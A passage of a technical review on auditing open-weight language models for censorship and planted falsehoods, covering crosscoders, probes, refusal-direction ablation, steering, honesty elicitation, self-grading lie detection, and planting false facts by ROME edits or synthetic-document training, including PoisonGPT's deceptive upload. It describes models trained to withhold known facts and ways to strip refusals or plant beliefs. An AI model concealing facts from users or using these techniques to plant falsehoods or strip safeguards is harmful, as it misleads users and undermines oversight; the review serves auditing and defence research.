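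The second alignment finding is a less independent replication than it appears. Jiralerspong and Bricken present the DeepSeek model as separate, but it started from Qwen3-8B's base, so both models may have acquired the feature from Alibaba's training. The result does show that the method can find the feature when the comparison uses a different American model.

One remedy is to use several reference models. Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, trained one dictionary on four models at once and then tried to describe a fifth with it. For Qwen2.5-7B, the four were Llama, Gemma, Mistral and OLMo, an American model. They kept the dictionary fixed and fitted only a new decoder D for Qwen. Whatever the dictionary failed to explain was the residual:

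r = h − Dz

where h is Qwen's activations and z is the feature strengths that the four reference models produced on the same text. A second sparse autoencoder, trained only on r, then looked for features outside the panel's common stock.

Qwen's activations could not be rebuilt accurately from the panel. Replacing them with the rebuilt ones disturbed Qwen's next-token predictions about seven times as much as when Qwen was a panel member. Among the leftover features, Wu and Che found a political cluster covering emergency powers, media suspensions during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing this cluster reduced refusals on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64%, and law-and-order framing on another set from 100% to 42%. It hardly changed the answers to 100 questions about mathematics, code, recipes and the weather.

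This is weaker evidence of a political slant than it looks, because any disturbance can only lower a rate that starts at 100%. The unrelated questions show that the steering didn't damage the model generally. Showing that it acted on the slant rather than on all political talk would require political prompts on which Qwen started out neutral, and Wu and Che looked for some but found none. When they held out Mistral instead, it also had a leftover political cluster, on surveillance, sanctions and the denial of protest permits, so a cluster of this kind is not by itself a sign of censorship.

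Wu and Che acknowledge that anything all the panel models share looks normal, so a panel with models more closely related to Qwen might make the political cluster look normal too. Using four reference models instead of one makes a single odd choice less likely to decide the result, but the result can still depend on which four are chosen. An auditor could repeat the analysis with a Chinese model in the panel and publish both results.

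### Origin, narrow changes and size

Finding a feature identifies a mechanism in the model, but doesn't show whether anyone put it there deliberately. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about where the features they found came from, and Anthropic says these could result from deliberate training decisions or arise unintentionally from the training data. Waight and colleagues made a Llama model more favourable to the Chinese government by training it on bulk text alone. A crosscoder might well find an alignment feature in that model too, though nobody had trained it to censor.

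An auditor could compare Qwen3-8B with its own base model, which Alibaba has also released, so that the bulk text is the same for both. Researchers at AI developers began with comparisons of this type. In *Stage-Wise Model Diffing*, Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on a model, then adjusted it after the model's further training to see which features had changed. The new crosscoder works less well for such comparisons. In early experiments, Jiralerspong and Bricken found "mirror features", where each version appears to have exclusive features that are similar to the other's. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues had also seen this problem. The method has so far worked better on unrelated models, where differences in training text and design are hardest to separate from the developer's choices.

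*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing crosscoders, including dedicated-feature crosscoders, fail to recover small changes from narrow training because these changes add so little to the total error. Its modified crosscoder did better in tests that included planted facts.

All four models in the original experiments had between 8 and 20 billion parameters. Anthropic calls the method "not a silver bullet" and had not applied it to frontier models when it published the work in March 2026. Later studies have mostly changed the method and kept the models small. Wu and Che used models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, Kassem and colleagues used none larger than 9 billion, and *Sparse Crosscoders for diffing MoEs and Dense models* (2026) trained its own five-layer models. Anthropic has used a form of model diffing on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5,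 to track how signs that the model recognised tests emerged during training. This required the weights from each stage, which outsiders don't get for closed models.

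## Probing and questioning a single open-weight model

A crosscoder needs a second model, and its results depend on which one the auditor picks. Other methods need only the model under audit. Some involve reading or changing the model's activations to learn how it handles a sensitive question. Others are meant to elicit facts the model usually omits or denies, or to detect which of its answers are false.

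### Why a perfect probe proves little

A linear probe is the cheapest way to look inside a model. Frank ran probes on nine open-weight models, using 24 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 24 matched questions on other subjects. For each question he recorded the activations at the last token, which in Qwen3-8B form a list of 4,096 numbers. He then calculated a weight for each number:

w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹ Xᵀy

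X holds the 48 lists of activations, y marks each question as sensitive or not, I is the identity matrix, and λ, which he set to 1, keeps the weights small. To classify a question, the probe multiplies each of the question's activations by its weight and adds up the results.

Frank's probes classified all 48 questions correctly in every model, at every layer he tried. This does not prove that the models have a special detector for Chinese politics, because in Qwen3-8B, probes also scored 100% at telling food from technology, science from history, and geography from music. Frank then shuffled the labels at random, so that "sensitive" and "not sensitive" meant nothing, and the probes still scored 100% from layer 3 onward.

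A probe fitted to only 48 points in 4,096 dimensions is almost guaranteed to score perfectly on the questions used to fit it. On a sheet of paper, a straight line can divide three points into any two groups, unless the points all lie on one line. With four points, some groupings are impossible. Each extra dimension allows one more point, so in 4,096 dimensions a flat boundary can divide 4,097 points in any way, barring unlucky alignments.

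A probe can classify questions left out of the fitting better than chance only if the two groups differ. When Frank held back some of the questions, probes with shuffled labels fell to about 50%, which is chance, while probes with the true labels scored 73% to 100%. He also held back whole topics. A probe fitted without any questions about Xinjiang can't use the word "Xinjiang" to classify those questions, so it has to rely on something that sensitive topics share. In eight models, probes scored 94% to 100% on this test.

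Those scores are somewhat inflated because Frank picked the best layer for each model after seeing the results. When he averaged over a fixed band of middle and later layers instead, the score for GLM-4-9B, from the Chinese company Zhipu, fell from 94.8% to 78.8%, and the score for Microsoft's Phi-4-mini fell from 99.0% to 83.3%. The other six models' scores changed much less.

Even a good score on held-out topics doesn't show that a model censors. People reviewed 32 Chinese-language answers from each of four models, and the answers had little relation to the probe scores:

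| Model | Probe accuracy on held-out topics | Most common kind of answer in Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.0% | Propaganda (94%) |
| Phi-4-mini | 99.0% | Evasion (59%) |
| GLM-4-9B | 94.8% | Accurate (88%) |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 93.8% | Propaganda (78%) |

Phi and Qwen2.5 have the same probe score, and GLM, which mostly answered accurately, scored slightly higher than the DeepSeek model.

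### Removing the pattern

To test whether the pattern for sensitive subjects causes the censorship, Frank ablated it. His formula, h′ = h − α(h · v)v, leaves this much of the pattern v in the activations:

h′ · v = (1 − α)(h · v)

At α = 2, the pattern has its original strength but the opposite sign, and most of Qwen3-8B's refusals persisted. They stopped at α = 8, where the reversed pattern is seven times as strong as the original. At α = 20, the text began to become incoherent. Frank therefore had to strongly reverse the pattern, not just erase it, to stop Qwen from refusing.

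Frank reports that three of the four models he treated this way, GLM-4-9B, the DeepSeek model and Phi-4-mini, then answered accurately. The fourth, Qwen3-8B, began to fabricate answers. It described Pearl Harbor when asked about Tiananmen, and Waterloo when asked about the Hundred Flowers campaign, a brief period in the 1950s when Mao invited criticism of the party. He puts the share of answers with a wrong event or date at 72%.

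His own tables support both results less strongly than this suggests. In the graded sample for the multi-model comparison, accurate answers rose from 15 of 32 before ablation to 17 after it, and evasive answers fell from six to four. Changes this small could easily be chance. The three models also had little censorship to remove, since they had refused between two and five of 48 prompts before ablation. The result is better evidence that ablation did the models no obvious harm than that it uncovered hidden facts.

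For Qwen3-8B, 39% of the 96 answers named the wrong event and 20% gave the wrong date, for a total of 59%. The total reaches about 72% only if it includes answers that lost the topic and produced generic filler. Another 19% were garbled, and 1% were accurate. The answers come from a range of strengths, so some of the damage may be due to strengths that were too high.

Frank concludes that Qwen3-8B stores facts about these events together with the signal that triggers the censorship. That may be true of the pattern he removed, but another intervention separated the two. Qwen3-8B described the Tiananmen protests and the reports of deaths when Jiralerspong and Bricken suppressed their "CCP alignment" feature. Frank's pattern may have represented the subject of the questions as well as their sensitivity. An auditor who had seen only his results might have concluded that Qwen3-8B lacked the facts.

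Frank also checked that the effect was specific to the political pattern. Removing patterns for sentiment or formality, or a random pattern, changed the refusal rate by at most 8.3 percentage points in any of five models. But removing the political pattern sometimes had little effect too. In Qwen3-8B, removing a pattern taken from Tiananmen questions cut refusals on Tiananmen from about 100% to zero, while removing one averaged over eight topics cut refusals on a broader set of questions only from 23.6% to about 18.4%. That drop is not much larger than the 2.8-point change from removing unrelated patterns in the same model. The method works best when the auditor already knows the suppressed topic.

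A pattern from one model did not work in another. When Frank applied Qwen3-8B's pattern to GLM-4-9B, refusals went from five in 48 to four. The two models' patterns had a cosine similarity of 0.004, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. Frank takes this as a sign that each company's training builds its own mechanism. However, two models' activations can't be compared number by number, so the similarity would be near zero even if the mechanisms were the same. Either way, an auditor has to extract a new pattern for every model.

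The number of examples matters too. Frank tested whether political censorship shares a pattern with ordinary safety refusals, because many tools for removing refusals derive their pattern from harmful requests. In Yi-1.5-9B, another Chinese model, the two patterns looked closely related with eight pairs of harmful and harmless prompts (cosine 0.83), but not with 120 pairs (0.06). In GLM-4-9B, the cosine was 0.93 for one set of political questions and 0.16 for a broader set. Frank recommends at least 60 to 90 pairs for such comparisons, but the GLM result shows that the choice of questions can still change the answer.

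In his follow-up, *How Alignment Routes*, Frank traced refusals to individual attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Removing one head that appeared to trigger refusals in Phi-4-mini weakened the signal in later heads, but the model still refused all 30 test prompts. Removing 26 heads at once still left 18 refusals. An internal measurement can therefore change without any change in what users see, so an audit that reports such a measurement should also report the model's answers.

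### Answers without reasoning

Frank started from a list of sensitive subjects. Cyberey and Evans (2025), in *Steering the CensorShip*, extracted patterns from a model's behaviour instead. They gave each prompt x a refusal score:

refusal(x) = Σ p(s | x) f(s)

Here s is a possible opening of the reply and p(s | x) is how likely the model is to write it. The value of f(s) is 1 if the opening is a refusal, −1 if the model complies, and 0 if it is unclear. Prompts with a high score count for more in the average that defines the pattern. The score suits an audit better than a yes-or-no label, because a model may refuse a question only some of the time.

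They then studied three models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 into versions of Qwen2.5. On 1,455 prompts that the Chinese government would probably object to, these models often skipped their reasoning, as R1 itself does:

| Model size | Refused | Skipped reasoning | Skipped reasoning but did not refuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 25% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 billion | 32% | 75% | 44% |
| 32 billion | 44% | 75% | 33% |

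The models skipped their reasoning on at most 3% of harmless prompts and about 5% of harmful ones. The answers in the last column matter most for an audit because they contain no refusal, and many appeared to follow the government's position.

An auditor can measure how likely the model is to skip its reasoning without having to read any answers. The reply begins with a marker that opens the reasoning, and the model then either starts reasoning or stops at once. Cyberey and Evans subtract the probability of starting from the probability of stopping, which gives a score between −1 and 1. The score requires one prediction per question and no LLM judge, so an auditor could screen a very large number of questions and read only the answers to those with high scores.

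The refusal rates that Cyberey and Evans report conflict with those of Naseh and colleagues, who found that the same distilled models censored at most 0.30% of 10,030 questions. The prompts may explain some of the difference, because one of Cyberey and Evans's sets consists of prompts that an earlier Qwen model had refused, which makes refusals by other Qwen-based models more likely. They also counted refusals by searching for typical phrases, which can flag a reply that goes on to answer. Neither point obviously explains a roughly hundredfold gap. Running both studies' questions on one model with the same settings would show whether the prompts or the methods are responsible.

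Cyberey and Evans could also steer the 7-billion-parameter model back into reasoning. The model then listed reasons why Tiananmen is taboo in China, including political suppression. On Taiwan's independence, the unmodified model upheld the One-China principle. Moderate steering made it acknowledge that the issue was complex, and stronger steering made it recognise Taiwan as an independent nation. The method doesn't show which of these positions, if any, is the model's real view, so steering is more useful for recovering facts that an auditor can check elsewhere.

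### Ninety questions and their reference facts

Casademunt and colleagues made the most thorough attempt to recover such facts, studying Qwen3-32B and the smaller Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which can also process images. They had GPT-5.2 write 80 questions on each of 12 subjects, including Falun Gong, Tibet, the Great Leap Forward and COVID-19, and had Qwen3-32B answer each of the 960 questions five times. They kept the 100 questions with the least accurate answers, tuned their techniques on ten, and tested them on the other 90.

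The 90 questions are therefore among those that Qwen3-32B answered worst, so the results don't show how often it gives false answers about these subjects in general. The selection also favoured questions that the model answered falsely over questions that it always refused. This makes the test harder, because removing a refusal is usually easier than correcting a false answer.

To score the answers, the researchers built a list of facts for each question. GPT-4.1-mini answered every question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split those answers into single claims. The researchers merged duplicates and dropped any claim that appeared in fewer than three of the 20 answers. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then rated its confidence that each remaining claim was correct. This left more than 1,500 facts, or about 17 per question. The facts for the question of why Liu Xiaobo was detained in 2008 include his role in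 drafting Charter 08 and the charge of inciting subversion.

Each model answered every question ten times under each technique, and Gemini marked each fact as mentioned, missing or contradicted. A fact counted as recovered if more of the ten answers stated it correctly than contradicted it, so a single correct mention was enough if none of the others contradicted it.

Both the model that supplied the facts and the model that checked them are American. This makes little difference for facts anyone can look up, such as that the founder of Falun Gong settled in the United States. But some of the "facts" are interpretations, such as that the lack of a transparent investigation into a police operation at a Hong Kong metro station deepened public suspicion. A Chinese model loses credit if its answer leaves out this interpretation, which came from an American model.

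Gemini's fact-checking prompt contained the claim and the question, but no documents. If GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini shared a mistake, a correct answer from Qwen would count as a contradiction. True details that GPT-4.1-mini seldom mentions also don't raise Qwen's score. GPT-4.1-mini recovered 97.8% of the facts, but this is partly circular because the list came from its own answers. The percentages are best read as agreement with a mostly factual American account. They are more reliable for comparing techniques on one model, because the list stays the same. Even then, a technique could raise Qwen's score just by making it sound more like an American model.

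### What worked on Qwen3

Casademunt and colleagues tried eight main techniques, some of which change only the text the model receives. The researchers told the model to be honest, began its reply for it, or wrote the opening of the user's next message and let the model continue. They also gave it 16 earlier exchanges in which it had answered unrelated questions correctly. In another technique, they dropped the chat format and had the model continue a plain document that contrasted a censored AI's answer with an unbiased AI's.

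The other three techniques change the model. One used published copies of Qwen from which third parties had removed the refusal pattern. Another steered the activations towards truthfulness. The last trained the model on examples of honesty that had nothing to do with China. The table gives the share of reference facts that each model recovered or contradicted over ten answers:

| Technique | 32B: recovered | 32B: contradicted | 8B: recovered | 8B: contradicted |
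|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 68.8% | 22.2% | 26.5% | 43.8% |
| Instruction to be honest | 76.1% | 19.6% | 26.9% | 42.0% |
| Starting the model's reply | 77.4% | 14.7% | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Starting the user's next message | 53.6% | 21.0% | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Plain document | 85.1% | 7.5% | 60.9% | 22.1% |
| Sixteen earlier exchanges | 85.9% | 8.3% | 49.7% | 37.9% |
| Refusal pattern removed | 85.7% | 9.0% | 42.5% | 38.0% |
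| Steering towards truthfulness | 84.9% | 9.9% | 39.5% | 37.0% |
| Honesty training | 77.3% | 16.6% | 73.2% | 20.2% |

Just asking the larger model, Qwen3-32B, repeatedly recovers many of the facts. A single answer from the unmodified model mentioned 44.9% of them on average, and ten answers together mentioned 68.8%. The four best techniques for this model all recovered 85% to 86%, with margins of error of two to three points, so there is no reason to prefer one of them.

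The smaller model gained most from honesty training, which raised its share from 26.5% to 73.2%. The same training was one of the less effective techniques on the larger model, so an auditor who tried only one technique could easily pick the wrong one. Telling the smaller model to be honest had almost no effect on the facts and roughly doubled its refusals, from 18% to 35% of answers.

Some techniques seem to work by disrupting the censorship rather than by encouraging honesty. Qwen3-32B also became more truthful when the earlier exchanges were ordinary chat unrelated to truthfulness. Adding more examples didn't help, and with 32 examples the improvement began to shrink. Casademunt and colleagues suggest that censorship training may have less effect in a conversation with several exchanges than on a single question.

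Training on Alpaca, a general set of instructions and answers, also made the models more truthful, but the gain disappeared when a DeepSeek model rewrote the answers before training. The researchers suggest that the original answers, written by a Western model, may have passed on some Western values. This can't explain the 73.2% from honesty training, because Qwen3-32B wrote that training data.

Starting the user's next message and having the model continue it failed on both models, although it had worked in earlier experiments on models trained to keep secrets. Qwen3-32B usually continued with an answer, but a censored one. The smaller model tended to stop after a few words. The researchers also added random noise to the activations, hoping to disturb the censorship more than the knowledge, but this helped so little that they left it out of the main comparison.

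Sparse autoencoders also did poorly. Casademunt and colleagues looked for features whose descriptions would reveal facts missing from the text the model was processing. They excluded China-related keywords from the descriptions so that the autoencoder couldn't succeed just by finding passages about the same subject. A few features seemed to add information, but most only reflected the words that activated them. Crosscoders did better on the same family of models because their task was easier. The auditor used a crosscoder feature to change the model's answer, then got the facts from that answer rather than from the feature's description.

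### Larger models

Casademunt and colleagues also tried the two best text-only techniques on three much larger open-weight models. The figures are again the share of facts recovered over ten answers:

| Model | No technique | Sixteen earlier exchanges | Plain document |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 26.1% | 92.0% | 86.7% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 41.3% | 87.4% | 91.7% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 39.5% | 67.2% | 80.5% |

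With the earlier exchanges in its context, R1's reasoning often mentioned that the user had been asking a wide range of factual questions, and R1 then answered the sensitive one too. It went from one of the least informative models in the study to within six points of GPT-4.1-mini. R1 improved more than either small Qwen model, perhaps because a larger model already contains more of the facts.

Qwen3.5 was the most resistant. With the 16 exchanges, it still contradicted 20.1% of the facts, compared with 3.6% for R1. One comparison can't show whether Alibaba trained Qwen3.5 to resist such methods, but an auditor shouldn't assume that a technique will keep working on later versions of a model.

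Both techniques involve only sending the model text and reading its output, so in principle they don't require access to the weights. Using a plain document requires an interface that accepts text outside the chat format, which chat services generally don't offer but anyone running an open-weight model has.

### A censored model as its own lie detector

Elicitation gives the auditor new answers. Lie detection leaves the answers as they are and tries to pick out the false ones. Casademunt and colleagues tested several detectors on the ordinary answers of the two Qwen3 models and measured each by its balanced accuracy:

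balanced accuracy = ½ (share of false answers flagged + share of true answers passed)

Guessing scores 50%, however many of the answers are false.

| Detector | Qwen3-32B's answers | Qwen3-VL-8B's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 91.8% | 96.3% |
| The same Qwen model, told that another model wrote the answer | 86.3% | 83.2% |
| The same Qwen model, asked whether its last answer was inaccurate | 75.3% | 34.4% |
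| Probe on activations | 71.3% | 82.7% |

Qwen3-32B graded its own answers almost as well as the uncensored GPT-4.1-mini did. It flagged 80.9% of the false answers and 8.3% of the true ones, compared with 89.8% and 6.1% for GPT-4.1-mini. The smaller Qwen flagged 95.5% of its own false answers but also 29.0% of its true ones. Both tasks were easier than real auditing because the researchers left out answers that were partly true and partly false.

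A likely reason is that post-training teaches a model how to reply when a user asks about Xinjiang. It may include little practice in judging somebody else's statement about Xinjiang, so that task doesn't trigger the learned evasion. Naseh and colleagues found something similar in R1, which censored its answers to direct questions but not its translations or summaries of articles on the same subjects. Judging is also easier than recalling, because the prompt supplies the claim for the model to compare with what it encodes. Casademunt and colleagues think the remaining gap with GPT-4.1-mini comes mostly from weaker ability or ambiguous answers, not from censorship.

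The result depended heavily on the question's wording. When asked directly whether its last answer was inaccurate, the smaller model answered yes for 20.5% of its false answers and 51.6% of its true ones, which is worse than guessing. That question puts the model back in the role of the assistant that gave the answer, which may reactivate the censorship.

Self-grading could help an auditor who has no answer key. Suppose the auditor collects answers on 10,000 topics, and ten of the answers contain inserted falsehoods. At Qwen3-32B's rates, the model would flag about eight of the ten, along with about 830 accurate answers. Only about one flagged answer in a hundred would contain an inserted falsehood. Still, the auditor would have fewer than a tenth of the answers left to check against outside sources, and would not have needed a list of sensitive subjects to narrow them down.

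Like other lie detectors, self-grading misses falsehoods that the model has learned as fact. The test questions suited the method because they favoured subjects on which Qwen3 sometimes answered correctly and so must have learned some of the facts. A developer who knew about the method could also train a model to approve the official account when grading, so the auditor would see no flags on that subject.

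Probes take less compute than asking the model, but it is less clear what they detect. Casademunt and colleagues trained their probe on 306 pairs of exchanges. In each pair, the model makes the same statement, for example that the blue whale is the largest mammal, once after an instruction to be accurate and once after an instruction to be inaccurate. Since the statement doesn't change, the probe can learn only the effect of the instruction.

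On Qwen3-32B, the probe flagged 85.7% of the false political answers but also 43.0% of the true ones. The researchers see the probes' success as further evidence that the models represent whether their censored statements are true. Their results on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, make this less certain. A randomly chosen false answer scored higher than a randomly chosen true one only 61% of the time in the larger model and 53% in the smaller (chance is 50%). A probe that detected falsehood in general should have done much better. These probes may instead respond to something that political falsehoods and obedience to a dishonest instruction have in common.

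### Whether the model knows and withholds

Casademunt and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the facts and are trained to conceal them. The recovered facts are good evidence for the first claim. The honesty training and the 16 exchanges contained nothing about the tested topics, so if Qwen's output then states that Liu Xiaobo helped to draft Charter 08, that information must come from earlier training.

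The model could also be guessing, because some of the reference facts are easy to guess. For example, one fact is that videos of the Hong Kong metro incident circulated widely on social media. The question describes the incident as a focal point for rumours and distrust, so a model could infer that the videos spread without having read about the event. The year the founder of Falun Gong left China is much harder to infer, so recovering it is better evidence of knowledge. The overall percentage counts both kinds of fact equally.

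Changing a model may also make it state more falsehoods. Removing the refusal pattern from the smaller Qwen cut its refusals from 17.6% to 0.6% of answers, but the share of answers that contradicted at least one fact rose from 45.4% to 57.8%. Some of the former refusals had evidently become falsehoods. Over ten answers, the edited model still recovered more facts than the original. The researchers could separate these facts from the errors using a list of reference facts, which an auditor investigating an unfamiliar subject would not have.

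The plain document adds the risk that the model will invent criticism, because the text labels one answer as censored and prompts the model for a better one. A model trained on a great deal of criticism of China could produce a plausible critical answer to almost any question in that format. An auditor can test for this by using the same format to ask about an event that never happened. If the model describes a massacre in a town where none occurred, its account of a real event needs much more support.

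*Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) objects to a stronger version of the claim, in which R1's censorship is a "detachable mask on a neutral core". It argues that the same weights can support several sets of norms, and that further adjustment produced both the censored and uncensored versions of R1. This matters a great deal for a question such as Taiwan's status, where an auditor who removes the official answer gets another position rather than a hidden truth. Dates and names are little affected, because they are right or wrong whichever version gives them.

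The best evidence that a model is withholding information comes from a specific fact that is hard to guess. Suppose Qwen denies such a fact in most ordinary answers, but states it in a few of them and again after 16 unrelated exchanges. If outside sources confirm the fact, coincidence and invention are both unlikely, and the auditor can then say that the model has learned the fact but usually does not state it.

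The facts that no technique recovers are harder to interpret. After honesty training, the smaller Qwen still contradicted 20.2% of the reference facts and never mentioned another 6.6%. It may still be withholding them, may never have learned them, or may have absorbed the official account instead. GPT-4.1-mini may also have been wrong about a few. Nobody outside Alibaba knows which facts its developers set out to suppress, so auditors can't tell from the released model how often each explanation applies.

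## Experiments with deliberately planted facts

Researchers can test an audit on a model they have altered themselves, because they know what it should find. They make an open-weight model state a falsehood or hide a behaviour, then measure whether an auditor who hasn't been told about the change can find it. They call the altered model a "model organism", after the mice and fruit flies that biologists study.

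### Two ways to plant a fact

One way to plant a false fact is to edit a model's weights directly. In 2022 Kevin Meng and colleagues published ROME, a method that changes a single association in one layer of a model, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. A year later the French company Mithril Security used ROME to show how an edited model could deceive people. It made GPT-J, an open-weight model, name Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the moon, then uploaded the result to Hugging Face under a name almost identical to that of GPT-J's real developer. The company itself disclosed the edit, and called the model PoisonGPT.

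The other way is to train the model on synthetic documents. A language model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and other texts as if the false claim were true, and the target model trains on them as it would on ordinary text. This resembles the experiment by Waight and colleagues in which Llama was trained on state media, except that here researchers choose the exact claim.

### How deeply planted facts take hold

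In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) compared both methods with a third, which asserts the false fact in a persuasive system prompt. They planted 24 false facts, usually one at a time, in a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. They tested whether the model used the fact in related tasks, whether it continued to affirm it when challenged, and whether its activations represented the fact as true.

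One planted fact was that cakes normally bake at 450°F, although the usual temperature is 350°F. Models trained on synthetic documents applied facts like this one when writing software, such as code for a smart oven, and when making rough estimates several steps removed from the fact. Direct edits did badly on these tests, often changing one statement or consequence and leaving the rest of the model's answers inconsistent with it.

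Slocum and colleagues challenged the models by telling them they had just been trained on something false and should answer from first principles. They also had Claude argue against the planted fact for four turns. Models that had been given the fact only in a prompt often gave it up. The document-trained models usually kept it, and some tried to convince Claude of it. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes training models to accept whatever facts the system prompt lists. This worked better than prompting an ordinary model, but the trained models still gave up the facts after repeated push-back.

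The results depended on how plausible the falsehood was:

| Kind of planted fact | Example | Usually survived challenge | Strictest probe detected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025 | Yes | No |
| Earlier event, false but conceivable | The golfer Dustin Johnson turned down the LIV tour in 2022 | Yes | In two of five cases |
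| Subtle technical error | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Yes | Mostly |
| Contradiction of basic knowledge | Gravity follows an inverse cube law | Often not | Mostly |

Slocum and colleagues planted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model. They trained the probes in the last column on labelled examples of both, which no outside auditor would have, and left out one subject at a time for testing. Even then, the probes could not tell the most plausible falsehoods from real knowledge. They did detect other falsehoods, but this may not show that the model represented those as false. The synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than normal web text, and the probes may have detected that instead.

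An ordinary truth probe, trained on general true and false statements, did worse. It usually classified the planted claim as true and the real fact as false, except for the most absurd claims. Asking the model to grade its own answers worked well on Qwen3 but would probably fail here too.

Slocum and colleagues also had a document-trained Qwen3-32B reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, and found almost no effect on how often it gave the planted answer. In its reasoning, the model sometimes mentioned that 350°F was common advice but still chose 450°F. An auditor who can read the reasoning might notice the rejected alternative and check it. The model trained on the false law of gravity used that law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to find the error in a text.

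Plausible falsehoods took hold best, and the probes were most likely to miss them. An altered death toll or a false name for the official who gave an order would be this kind of falsehood, and a censor rarely needs to plant a less plausible one, such as a false law of physics.

### Detecting a direct edit

Direct edits are easier to find because they leave a recognisable mark in the weights. *Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) used each of four editing methods to change up to 1,000 facts in two older models, GPT-J and GPT2-XL, and then tested a simple classifier on them. The classifier used the model's activations and the probabilities of its most likely next words. One of the methods, ROME, makes a model unusually confident about the edited fact, and the classifier's F1 score for ROME edits (which combines how many edits it caught with how many of its flags were right) reached 98%. For MEND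 edits, the score fell as low as 54%. On an unedited model, it was just under 50%.

The classifier needed only 126 training examples. After training on edits to the original GPT2-XL, it also worked on a further-trained version of the model, so an auditor could train it on edits to a clean copy. But the auditor has to know which editing method to use for training and which facts to check. *Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) reports that such detectors generalise poorly to editing methods they were not trained on. *Position* (2025), a paper on the dangers of model editing, also describes the detectors as having limited practical use.

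Youssef, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs*, removed the need for a list of facts. ROME changes one matrix of weights, W, by adding the product of two lists of numbers:

W′ = W + uvᵀ

Any matrix can be written as a sum of such products, ordered by size. Youssef and colleagues suspected that the edit would be among the largest ones, and in GPT2-XL the largest was almost identical to it. They deleted the largest few products from the edited matrix and checked whether the old answer came back. It did for about 94% of edits to GPT2-XL, 80% to Llama 3 and 63% to Qwen2.5. In Qwen2.5, roughly a quarter of the inserted answers remained.

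They also trained models to output the inserted answer when given the edited matrix and no question. This recovered 96% of the answers inserted into Llama 3 and 91% of those inserted into Qwen2.5. It recovered only slightly fewer when the edits concerned types of fact missing from the training. An auditor who recovered the word "Gagarin" this way would still have to work out which question it answered. The training used 600 practice edits, all made to the clean matrix. An auditor who had only the suspect model would have to make the practice edits on top of the hidden edit.

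These methods are designed for direct edits, which Slocum and colleagues found to be shallow. Training on synthetic documents affects many more weights, and the 2024 paper explicitly left this kind of training for later work. A developer who wanted a falsehood to hold up under questioning would have good reason to use synthetic documents instead of direct edits.

### Comparing the altered model with the original

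If the auditor has a copy of the model from before the falsehood went in, document training can be surprisingly easy to spot. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, gave both copies the same 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the planted fact. At each of the first five tokens, they averaged the difference in the middle layer's activations:

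δⱼ = average of (hⱼ in the altered model − hⱼ in the original)

They then translated δ into the words it made most likely, which included "culinary" for a model trained on false baking advice. Adding δ to the model's activations had an even clearer effect. When asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, the model started describing a method for making cakes.

Minder and colleagues gave this material to an AI investigator based on GPT-5 and asked it what each of 33 models had been trained on. Twenty of the models had planted false facts, and the rest had hidden preferences, secret words or a habit of giving bad advice. The investigator could also ask both the altered model and the original a limited number of questions. A second model graded the investigator's report from 1 to 5. For the false facts, a 2 meant that the investigator had named the general subject, and higher grades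 required specific claims.

| What the investigator had | Models graded 2 or higher | Models graded 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|
| Activation differences and 5 questions | 91% | 30% |
| Activation differences and no questions | 82% | 24% |
| 50 questions and no activation differences | 39% | 1% |

The 91% therefore mostly reflects success at naming the subject of a planted falsehood. An investigator who reports "something about baking" saves the auditor a long search, but the auditor still has to find the false temperature.

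Brzozowski, Dubanowska and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Finetuning Prior*, recovered the claims themselves. They used the same planted facts but compared the two models' output probabilities instead of their activations. They started each text with nothing, or with one word such as "The" or "In", and chose each next token according to

log p = (1 + β) log p(altered) − β log p(original)

At the default β = 1, the formula favours tokens to which the altered model gives a much higher probability than the original does. In an invented example, suppose the altered model gives "350" a probability of 0.5 and "450" a probability of 0.2, while the original gives them 0.6 and 0.01. The altered model alone would write "350" more often than "450". The formula gives them relative weights of 0.5² / 0.6 ≈ 0.4 and 0.2² / 0.01 = 4, so "450" becomes about ten times as likely as "350".

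In 16 of 20 cases, this method recovered at least two specific planted details, such as drug names or vote counts. Under the same grading, the activation differences usually revealed only the subject. The method also turned up a fictional Dr. Elena Rodriguez, who appeared as a baking researcher, the chair of a drug regulator's committee and an expert on Roman concrete, because the Claude model that wrote the synthetic documents had kept reusing the character. Finding the same fictional expert in unrelated fields is good evidence that a model trained on machine-written text, though a developer may use such text for innocent reasons.

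Kassem and colleagues modified the crosscoder to detect narrow changes by making the features reserved for differences account for the gap between the two models' activations. Their version found a feature responsible for the planted change in all ten models they tried, including two with false facts, while older versions found one in four to six. Amplifying the baking feature in the original model made that model endorse the false oven temperature too. When they compared a Llama model with an identical copy of itself, no feature stood out, which is the correct result. This is the easiest possible test for false alarms, and a copy with harmless further training would be a harder one.

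### How ordinary text hides the trace

All of these comparisons benefit from narrow training. When every document is about baking, a constant bias towards baking helps the model predict them, and that bias is what shows up on unrelated text. Minder and colleagues tested this explanation by removing the bias. The altered models then predicted the planted documents less well, and two of the three models tested predicted ordinary text better.

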